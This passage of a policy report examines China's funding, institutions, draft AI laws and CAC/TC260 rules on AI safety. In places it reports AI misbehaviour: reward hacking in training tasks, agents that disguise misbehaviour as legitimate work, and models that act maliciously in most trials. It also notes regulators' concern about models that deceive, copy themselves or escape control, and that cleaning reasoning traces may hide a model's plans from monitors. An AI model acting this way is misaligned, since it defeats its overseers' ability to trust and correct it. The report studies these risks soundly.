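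Comparing fields that a plan names with fields that were proposed but rejected is difficult for two reasons. The drafters don't publish the proposals they reject, so researchers would have to reconstruct them from ministry reports, advisers' articles and the Party's consultations. A university that wins money for a named field may also move staff into it from an unnamed one, which would make the gap between the two fields look larger than the new money the plan brought in.

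Changes in local leadership offer another test, because they alter a city's priorities for reasons that have little to do with its existing industries. Fang and colleagues studied Party secretaries and mayors who moved directly from one city to another. The new city became somewhat more likely to support industries that the official had supported in the old one, even after accounting for neighbouring cities' choices. Officials' preferences therefore change what a city puts in its policies. Showing that they also change what it pays for would require repeating the test with subsidies or research grants.

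A useful test is to compare funding for AI safety with funding for an AI research topic of similar size that the 15th Outline doesn't mention. If funders' calls for both grow at the same pace after March 2026, the plan's wording has probably added little. The calls from 2024 and 2025 are equally important, because any safety topic in them was getting money before the drafters wrote about it.

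## Money for AI safety research

In November 2024, sixteen months before the NPC approved the Outline, the University of Science and Technology Beijing posted a call for research proposals with a section on AI governance and safety. The topics included alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human intentions and values, and red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. The call included its budget, the number of projects and a full list of topics, so outsiders can estimate how much of the money might go to safety. Most Chinese calls for AI research include less of this information.

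### A call worth 35 million yuan

The information sciences department of NSFC sponsored the call, and the university only passed it on to its staff. In its guide for applicants, the department listed incomplete rules on governance and safety among the weaknesses of Chinese AI, along with a lack of original results, a shortage of good data and the high cost of training models. It asked applicants to test their work on Chinese hardware and software and to plan for open-source release.

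The department offered 12 research directions in three groups:

- Four on data: the structure of complex training data, synthetic data, reliable datasets, and ways of combining data at different levels of detail.
- Five on generative AI: smaller models for phones and similar devices, models that recognise emotions, models that mix text, images and video, simulations of the physical world, and industry models built on new designs.
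- Three on governance and safety.

One of the safety directions covers ways to evaluate the security and privacy risks of AI agents, both singly and working together. Another, on models' "intrinsic" safety and controllability, includes reverse-engineering a model's neurons and detecting abnormal behaviour, but also watermarks and fingerprints that protect the owner's copyright. The last direction includes alignment and red teaming, along with methods for recognising AI-generated content and testing for fairness. The directions don't mention AI helping people build weapons, and the closest topic to loss of control is abnormal behaviour.

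NSFC's guide didn't require applicants to cover everything in a research direction, so a team could win a safety grant to design copyright watermarks.

NSFC set aside 35 million yuan (about US$5 million) to fund 10 to 15 two-year projects, at an average of 2 to 3 million yuan each. It reserved no money for any one group of directions, and if it funded only ten projects, at least two of the 12 directions would get nothing. If NSFC split the total evenly by direction, governance and safety would receive 8.75 million yuan, or about 4.4 million a year. The direction that includes alignment and red teaming would receive 2.9 million over the two years, enough for one project.

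### The national AI programme and explainable AI

The national major programme on new-generation AI should offer a better test of the plan's influence, because it issued calls both before and after the Outline. For the 2025 round, researchers in Shanghai could apply from 7 to 30 November 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). The 2026 round closed on 16 July, four months after the NPC's vote. If safety made up a larger share of the topics in the 2026 round than in the 2025 round, that would be some evidence that the plan's wording had influenced a funder.

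Outsiders can't easily make the comparison. NYU Shanghai's notice to staff, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), refers them to the application system or the grants office for the list of topics. Neither notice includes a budget.

The list matters because, under the 2026 rules, a project has to meet every evaluation indicator that the programme's office sets for its topic. A project can include up to five sub-projects and ten institutions. NSFC let applicants choose their own part of a direction, but here the officials who write the guide largely decide what the work will be. If they include an indicator on dangerous abilities, the whole consortium has to meet it, but otherwise a team has little reason to spend money on the subject.

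The rules also bar anyone already leading a project in this programme or in the National Key R&D Programmes from leading a new one, and nobody may take part in more than two projects. A professor who wins a three-year project on faster models therefore cannot lead one on testing them until it ends, and China already has few established safety groups.

CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, a translation of NSFC's announcement, lists poor robustness and poor explainability among the problems that NSFC's explainable AI programme is meant to solve. Safety researchers care about both, but NSFC organised the programme around three scientific problems: the mathematical principles of deep learning, new methods that combine rules with learning and need less labelled data, and applications in fields such as physics. NSFC also described the programme as supporting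 China's "dominant" position in international competition over science and technology.

Two of the three problems could count as safety research if the term covers all work on understanding models, but none would if it covers only work aimed at preventing harm. The programme was running before the Outline's drafters promised deeper research on interpretability, so new grants for explainable AI after March 2026 would not by themselves show that the plan had changed anything.

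In June 2026, NSFC's management sciences department opened a smaller call for research on how AI affects the economy and society. Its sub-topics, listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* (2026), include employment, education, health care, governance and global cooperation. None of them concerns emergencies caused by AI, although the grant type is called "emergency management".

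| Call | Safety-related topics | Share of topics |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC, data science and AI (November 2024) | Agent risks, model controllability, content recognition and alignment | 3 of 12, or 1 of 12 counting only alignment and red teaming |
| NSFC, explainable AI (2025) | Robustness and explainability | 0 to 2 of 3, depending on the definition |
| National AI programme (2025 and 2026) | Topics available through the application system | Unknown |
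| NSFC, AI's effects on society (June 2026) | Governance and global cooperation, at most | 0 to 2 of 8 |

### How small the sum is

NSFC gave 37.07 billion yuan to 58,800 projects in 2025 (Li 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*). The 35-million-yuan call equals about 0.09 percent of that, and its estimated safety portion about 0.02 percent. A funding floor for safety of 1 percent of NSFC's 2025 grants would have required 371 million yuan, about 42 times the safety portion of this call.

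The problem was that there were very few of these projects. Each received 2 to 3 million yuan, three to five times the average NSFC grant of about 630,000 yuan.

CGTN (2026) reports that the budget for NSFC's science fund will also rise by 2.4 billion yuan in 2026, to 41.86 billion. The increase is more than 270 times the safety portion of the 2024 call. NSFC's council has reviewed a draft of the foundation's plan for 2026–2030. The foundation's director, Dou Xiankang, described the plan's aims in general terms, such as original innovation and support for major national needs. AI safety could qualify as a national need, as could almost everything else in the Outline.

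The state's investment in AI companies is larger still. Cao's news article *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* describes a 60-billion-yuan fund that the government set up in January 2025 under the guidance of the industry and finance ministries. Part of the capital comes from the state's semiconductor fund. Zhang Jianhua, the MIIT official who oversees the new fund, said it would invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and singled out robots and other embodied AI. The new fund's capital is nearly 7,000 times the estimated safety portion of the NSFC call.

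These comparisons are rough. The investment fund buys shares to make a profit, while NSFC gives its money away. The 60 billion yuan is a headline figure to be invested over several years, and Chinese funds have often raised much less than they announced. In the NSFC comparison, the 35 million yuan covers two years of direct costs, excluding overheads, while the 37.07 billion is a total for one year. If that total counts only money paid out during 2025, the fair figure for the safety portion is half as large, about 0.01 percent.

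A more serious problem is that the 8.75 million yuan covers only what one department might have spent on safety through one call. NSFC funds 18 categories of programme, and in many of them researchers propose their own topics. Some of the 58,800 projects must concern AI safety, though nobody has published a total. The figure also excludes provincial grants and any research by the military or the security ministries, so the national total is certainly higher.

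### More papers, and what they cost

Research output suggests that funding is much higher. The consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which covers Concordia's July 2026 study. Concordia's earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gave an average of nearly 15 a month for the months before May 2024. The number of research groups Concordia considers important rose from 11 to 28 over the same two years. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

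At the April 2026 rate, Chinese researchers would publish 684 papers a year. If the safety portion of the NSFC call, 4.4 million yuan a year, were their only funding, they would have about 6,400 yuan per paper. That would hardly pay one researcher for a month, let alone buy computing time, so most of the money clearly comes from other sources.

The Outline can't explain the increase in papers. The NPC approved it only weeks before the April count, and most of the papers must have been under way by then. Earlier signals, such as the Central Committee's call for AI oversight in July 2024, may have contributed, but so may better models, which give researchers more to study. Counts for single months are also an unreliable guide to the trend, because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. The total number of AI papers has probably grown too, so safety's share of them may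 have risen much less than the count.

More papers don't necessarily make models safer. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in the consultancy's own tests of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Why independent groups have so little

The universities dominate partly because others struggle to get money. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and former ChinaTalk analyst, described people who work on AI safety outside established institutions as having "basically no money". He wrote that philanthropy is limited, few independent groups can offer a full-time job, and the rules for non-profit work favour people already backed by an institution.

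NSFC's rules support his claim. Its 2024 call was open only to people with a senior professional title who applied through an institution registered with NSFC. Students, postdoctoral researchers and people without an employer could not apply. A talented engineer who left a company to study deceptive behaviour in models independently would have been ineligible.

Charitable donors could fill the gap. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, according to figures from Tsinghua University and Yishan Data cited by EconoTimes. The research money equals two fifths of NSFC's grants for 2025, but nobody publishes how much of it reaches AI safety. Companies gave more than three quarters of all donations, and a company that wants recognition for a gift has good reason to choose a famous university over a small research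 group.

Foreign donors face extra steps. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which files each temporary activity and handles the money through its bank account. A small safety group whose foreign donor has no office in China therefore needs a Chinese organisation willing to vouch for the donor's interest in AI. Since 2023 the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership, which may discourage donors from backing research that could embarrass a ministry.

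The remaining source of money is selling services. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe a safety community they founded in China that plans to inspect the training tasks Chinese AI companies buy from outside suppliers. Many such tasks have flaws that let a model earn credit without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun report that two thirds of the tasks in one set released by the electronics company Xiaomi leaked information through the code's change history. They say several companies are interested, and they are also seeking donations and investment.

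A research group that depends on AI companies as customers can study the faults those companies want to fix, but it will find it harder to publish an unwelcome result about one of them.

### Safety work on the payroll

Grants may be a poor measure of spending on safety research. Universities pay professors' salaries from their general budgets, so when a professor spends a third of the year on alignment, no record labels that part of the salary as safety funding. The same applies to government laboratories. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, notes that safety is not Shanghai AI Lab's stated focus. But the lab built SALAD-Bench, a safety test, and included tests of truthfulness and resistance to attack in OpenCompass, its widely used platform for evaluating models.

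Companies pay for safety work too. Alibaba has published a report on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening, according to AI Safety in China. In October 2026 Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's owner ByteDance, planned a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The department would keep models within human intentions and safety limits, with extra spending on the safety of agents. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the company was looking for 10 researchers worldwide.

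Even small company teams would cost more than the grants. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. If five companies do, and each person costs 1 million yuan a year, their combined payroll would be 25 to 50 million yuan, six to eleven times the yearly safety portion of the NSFC call. At that rate, ByteDance's ten new researchers alone would cost more than twice that portion.

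The reply is right about the total, and judging Chinese safety research by its grants would badly underestimate it. The reply is less convincing about what the money is for. Companies have to keep chatbots from producing banned content and agents from embarrassing them in front of customers, and they will pay for safety research that helps with either. CMLKevin and Sun report from conversations with employees that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on making models more capable, and that companies consider delays too costly. The two are raising money for their own project, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but a team of five to ten people at a company racing to release its next model is unlikely to delay the release.

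## Offices, institutes and the unfinished AI law

Research grants run out after a few years, but a plan can also leave behind offices and laws that outlast it. The New Generation AI Development Plan, a special plan that the State Council issued in July 2017, is a good test of this because it has goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and two of those deadlines have passed.

### The governance goals of 2017

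The planners wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 (English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). They also set governance goals for the same years, but without numbers. By 2020 China would have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025 it would have an initial system of AI laws and norms and be able to assess and control AI *anquan*, which the translators render as "security". By 2030 the laws and norms would be more comprehensive.

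| Year | Goal | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ethical norms in some areas | Partly met | Governance principles in 2019, but a fuller ethics code only in 2021 |
| 2020 | Regulations in some areas | Met | Rules on labelling deepfakes, in force from January 2020 |
| 2025 | Initial system of AI laws and regulations | Partly met | Data and privacy laws of 2021 and CAC rules, but no AI law |
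| 2025 | Initial system of ethical norms | Met, except for ethics reviews | Ethics code of 2021; review rules for AI came in April 2026 |
| 2025 | Safety assessment and control | Partly met | CAC's assessments of chatbots and tests by a state think tank |
| 2030 | More comprehensive laws and norms | Not yet due | No official draft of an AI law |

How strictly to judge the result depends on how one reads the word "initial". Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview for clients of law firms, concludes that the framework had largely taken shape by the end of 2025, citing the Cybersecurity, Data Security and Personal Information Protection Laws and the CAC's rules on algorithms and synthetic media. Quan Heng, an NPC deputy and Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, was less satisfied. In a 2025 proposal reported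 in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, he argued that the existing laws each cover a single element, such as data, and that local regulations rank too low to govern a technology used across regions.

Ethics made the most progress. An expert committee set up by MOST and chaired by Xue Lan published eight principles in 2019 and a longer code in 2021. The rule that sets requirements for companies came four months after its deadline. MIIT published a draft in August 2025, and the government issued the final trial version in April 2026. According to the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, companies and universities that build AI must set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. CSET explains that the committees must confirm that a system neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order, so a reviewer could spend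 most of the time on either concern.

Progress on safety assessment is harder to judge. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk, according to AI Safety in China, and non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. Chinese testers can therefore measure at least one dangerous ability. But the models were already available to download, so a bad rating came too late to stop their release. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

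Work on a shared national AI safety benchmark began only after the deadline. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started to build one, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns.

Much of the Outline's safety language predates Xi's 2025 speech. In 2017, planners had already asked for an early warning mechanism for AI, supervision of the whole process from algorithm design to use, and AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase Xi used in 2018. When drafters promised life-cycle risk management and early warning in 2026, they were renewing a nine-year-old commitment. That is a bad sign for the new promise, though the two texts addressed different dangers. The 2017 planners told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

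### From the science ministry to the planning ministry

The 2017 plan assigned responsibility more clearly than the Outline's safety paragraph does. A national leading group on science reform was to coordinate the work, and MOST was to house an implementation office. The State Council also asked for an expert advisory committee, a responsible body for each task, and yearly and mid-term evaluations. The plan produced institutions quickly. MOST opened the office in November 2017 with fifteen ministries and agencies as members.

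The Party dismantled much of this arrangement in March 2023, when it reorganised its own bodies and the ministries. It abolished the leading group and put the new Central Science and Technology Commission above MOST, which became the commission's staff office. MOST gave up several tasks, including policy for high-tech industry, which went to MIIT. The national committee on science ethics became an expert body under the commission. The reform also created the National Data Administration, which NDRC manages and which took over digital planning work from the CAC.

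NDRC has become the leading agency on AI policy. It coordinates AI+, and its officials now comment publicly on the AI law more often than those of any other agency. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan treats NDRC as the first candidate to lead a Chinese delegation on AI, with the foreign ministry's arms control department as the alternative. He suggests talking to MIIT about applications and industry standards. MOST, NDRC, the CAC and MIIT all had supporting roles in the earlier round of US–China talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

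Dividing responsibility among so many agencies can slow safety work. Suppose a university team finds that a popular model gives real help with growing a pathogen. The CAC supervises the public chatbot, MIIT oversees the company's industry, MOST oversees research ethics, and other agencies handle biosafety. Any of them could act, and each could reasonably expect another to do so first. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), complains more generally of weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority in an essay summarised by AI Safety in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which is about US–China talks, argues that a leader's endorsement achieves nothing unless some agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

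Overlapping responsibilities have also kept work going. MOST handled research ethics until the reorganisation weakened the ministry, and MIIT then took up the part on AI, including the ethics reviews in several cities. If only one ministry had been responsible, the work might have stalled in 2023. But a ministry whose main job is to help industry grow now runs the reviews, which is absorption in the sense of Section 1.

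### How the AI law left the agenda and returned

The State Council listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature in its plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it dropped the item and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", Geopolitechs notes. That October the NPC's Standing Committee instead added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, with general commitments to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China found no new legal requirement in it, while Zhi Zhenfeng, another CASS scholar, told Legal Daily that it gives trustworthy and controllable AI a solid legal basis. Ministries can cite the clause when they write rules, but companies would find it hard to violate because its commitments are so general.

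NPC deputies kept asking for an AI law. But the legislature's committees gave no meaningful update on it in their 2025 year-end reports, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. In March 2026 the Standing Committee only renewed its promise of "legislative research".

The State Council then used firmer language in its legislative plan of 11 May 2026, which calls for faster "comprehensive" legislation on AI and for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature published its own plan the same day. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes its line on AI, under which "relevant parties" are to speed up research and drafting, and deliberation will be arranged as circumstances allow. The legislature used almost the same wording in 2025. The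 government wants to move faster, but the legislature, which would pass the law, hasn't set a date for deliberation.

NDRC has since repeated the promise twice. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the government would speed up the AI law, and likened AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at NDRC, spoke of a "foundational" law, together with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's report on the event, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The government has published no draft either.

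### The scholars' drafts

Legal scholars have filled the gap with drafts of their own. The CASS group, led by Zhou Hui, published the first in August 2023. It would have required developers to get a government permit for anything on a "negative list" of risky AI, and companies with foundation models to commission a yearly report from an independent, mostly external body, according to DigiChina. Two articles required human control of AI, including when it operates autonomously. The group's latest version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps licensing. A rival draft from 2024 gives more space to liability and would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

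The newest drafts of an AI law come from Zhejiang University. Its scholars presented version 1.0, which has 99 articles in eight chapters, on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Academics interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft protects users' rights and also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

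Version 2.0 followed on 7 November and concentrates on AI agents. According to 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, it is meant to settle whether a user must pay when an agent orders the wrong takeaway, whether asking an agent to make a transfer gives it legal authority to deal with third parties, and whether a platform can turn away an agent that has its user's consent.

These are everyday disputes, and courts already have to decide a growing number of them. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify*, finds that the rise in cases has strengthened calls for a general law. If court cases finally produce one, its drafters will have the most to go on in areas where people have already sued each other, which do not yet include catastrophic misuse. Zhou's recent essay starts from catastrophic misuse. As a further step after a comprehensive law, he wants the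 State Council to have a "safety valve", a power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems under strict criteria.

The final AI law may differ substantially from any of these drafts. CASS scholars drafted a privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text appears in the law that took effect in 2021.

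### What the delay shows

That privacy law took effect 16 years after its first draft. The AI law has been on the official agenda for about three and a half years, so the delay alone is weak evidence that leaders have lost interest. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the 2024 draft, adds that items are added to and dropped from legislative plans. The Stamp Tax Law was left out of some yearly plans and still passed.

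She also sees legislators changing their method, adding AI provisions to other laws as they revise them. Her example is the Road Traffic Safety Law, which could cover assisted driving, as AI Safety in China reports. Later events partly support her view. The State Council planned to submit an amendment to that law in 2026, and traffic regulation was among the subjects at the Standing Committee's August session, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). But the method depends on having a suitable law to amend. Such laws exist for cars, personal data and medicines, but no existing law is an obvious place for rules about a model that its operators can't control.

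Even without an AI law, companies must follow the CAC's rules. In 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office opened investigations into three AI services for resuming operations without approval or adequate security measures.

Under China's general laws on penalties and licensing, a ministry acting alone can impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, and it can't create a new kind of licence. The legislature or the State Council would therefore have to act before the current AI regulators could require permits for the most capable models or halt a training run. Zhi Zhenfeng wants the government to raise algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years, but he would write a single AI law only when conditions are ripe. His three conditions are an understanding of the technology, of how industry uses it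 and of current regulation, and officials can always say that one of these is incomplete.

The dispute over who should be in charge probably matters as much. The CASS draft includes a dedicated AI regulator, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, and such a body would have to take work from the CAC, MIIT or both. Dai Xin of Peking University argues, in the same interview as Zhi, that the core of the law should be the division of decision-making powers and procedures, which is what ministries find hardest to agree on. Zhou also concedes that Chinese legal scholars have reached no consensus on whether a comprehensive law is needed now. The delay is consistent with a government that takes AI seriously but hasn't decided who should control it. It is weaker evidence of how worried anyone is about frontier risk, because most of the arguments over the law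 concern other things.

### The association and the institutes

Specialists have built organisations without waiting for a law. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of the China AI Safety and Development Association describes it as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are among its leading figures. The association has so far mostly represented Chinese experts in international discussions and offered advice at home. People who work under its name keep their posts at the member institutions, and it doesn't publish a budget. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of a government department and employs its own testers.

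Yi Zeng, the scientist who warned the UN Security Council about extinction, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024. In November 2025 he co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, with about 40 contributors. It proposed international emergency protocols, including suspending risky experiments and halting deployment. The CAC organises the conference, so the proposal reached the regulator's own event. It may not have gone much further, since the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, according to AI Safety in China.

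Shanghai AI Lab is by far the strongest of these bodies technically, with its own researchers and computing power. With Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it built PACEbench, which tests whether models can attack realistic networks with several machines and working defences. None of the seven models tested in 2025 got past the defences, though newer models may well be able to. The lab also trains its own models, so it has a conflict of interest when it evaluates its competitors' models.

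None of these organisations is a regulator. They can publish worrying results and brief officials, but they have no legal power to make a company hand over a model before release.

### A network, or the start of an agency

On this evidence, a sceptic would say the association exists in name only. It has no power over developers, and its members had their jobs, laboratories and government contacts before it existed. If it closed, the amount of safety testing in China would hardly change.

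Chinese administrative history gives reason for more patience, because weak bodies have gained power before. In 2011 the State Council created the office that became the CAC by giving its existing information office an additional name, and it said it was not setting up a new institution. Today the CAC decides which chatbots the public can use. The environment ministry, which enforced the sulphur dioxide cuts from 2008, had also been a weaker agency for years. On a smaller scale, the ethics work under the 2017 plan grew from an expert committee's principles in 2019 into a rule for companies in 2026.

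However, these examples include only bodies that grew, and it is easy to forget the many committees that didn't. The nameplate office gained its power in 2014, when Xi took charge of a new Party group on cybersecurity and made the office its staff, rather than by quietly doing good work. Xi has given a speech on AI safety, but there is no comparable Party group for it.

If authority does come, it may go to a member of the association rather than to the association itself. CAICT already tests models, writes standards and reports to MIIT, so the ministry could make CAICT's test results count towards a release decision far more easily than a network could be turned into an agency. The tests would then have a responsible body, a budget and perhaps consequences, and MIIT would decide what they cover.

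## How regulators and standards bodies take in AI safety

The CAC can keep a model off the market, which the safety association and the institutes cannot do. Since 2023 a company has needed the CAC's acceptance before it offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China. The CAC built this system without a plan target, a new agency or an AI law. Extending it is the easiest way for officials to act soon on the Outline's safety paragraph, but how much that would help depends on what the CAC checks.

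### A chatbot applies for approval

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm registration for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot.

Registration mostly consists of a form in which the company tells the CAC what the service does, what type of algorithm it runs on and how the company has assessed the risks. Officials have 30 working days to accept a complete application, and they publish a short description of the algorithm.

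The security assessment takes more work. The company sends its provincial cyberspace office the service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, the test questions and a report on its own tests. Provincial officials check the file, try out the model and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. A product that only connects to a model the CAC has already accepted goes through a shorter local registration. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

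The tests come from TC260's Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, published in February 2024. A company has to meet minimum scores in three areas:

- **Training data.** Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content.
- **Answers.** The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
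- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass the test by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

A company whose model falls short corrects it and applies again. The CAC publishes the services it accepts but not those it turns down, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. A provider that breaks the measures risks a warning, public criticism, an order to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspension. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products. Its targets included tools that undress people in photographs, tools that clone faces and voices, and services that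 had skipped registration.

### What the questions are about

TC260 lists 31 risks in five categories, and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
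| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

Three quarters of the required test questions concern politics, public order, morals and discrimination. The 31 risks do not include helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, deceiving testers or resisting shutdown. A company could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism, but it is not required to. TC260's 2024 text advises providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no questions or pass mark for these risks.

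The pass mark is also too lenient for such dangers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That error rate is tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions on growing a pathogen, where one correct answer may be all someone needs.

The assessment also comes late, because the requirement applies only when a company offers a service to the public. Companies can train a model, use it internally and, on most readings, publish its weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy) without one.

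Chinese researchers can test for the dangers missing from the CAC's test. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a team at Fudan University that built a system for generating test environments for agents and found that weaker agents cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguise misbehaviour as legitimate work. Another group, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile, gave ten advanced models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. The CAC could borrow such methods, so the gap in its test has more to do with what it wants to know than with what it can measure.

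Content control can also change how testers interpret a result. CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive material in 6 percent of the reasoning and called it a "new type of content security risk", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI. Researchers who worry about loss of control find the same text useful because a model may reveal a bad plan in it. If developers train models to keep sensitive material out of their reasoning to satisfy the regulator, they could lose one of the few ways to see such a plan.

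### Which documents bind

Companies deal with several kinds of official text on AI safety, and most of them are voluntary on paper.

| Type of text | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry rules | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding, with penalties |
| Mandatory national standard | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) | Binding |
| Recommended national standard | Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Voluntary, but the CAC's assessment relies on it |
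| Joint guidelines | AI agents (May 2026) | Instructions, with no penalties of their own |
| Framework | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice |

The basic security requirements are an example of a text moving up this table. TC260 issued a draft in October 2023 and a technical document four months later. The technical document had no legal force of its own, but cyberspace offices used it to judge applications. The requirements then became a recommended national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The process took about two years, less time than the AI law has already been on the official agenda.

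The framework could follow the same path. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's first version as a governance "toolbox", not a new hard law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in September 2026 that the latest version isn't compulsory either, but that regulators can judge companies against it. He added that following it would improve a company's standing with customers. Companies that expect the CAC to judge them this way have a reason to comply early.

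### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two bodies from the CAC's own system among the drafters of version 3.0: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
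|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risk | Faults in the technology; misuse | Adds wider effects, such as on jobs and ethics | Keeps the three groups, with separate entries for agents, robots and effects on cybersecurity |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | A possibility after a sudden leap in intelligence, with a principle on preventing it | Partly a present problem, with reported cases |

In the first version, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out AI one day gathering resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. A year later they added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

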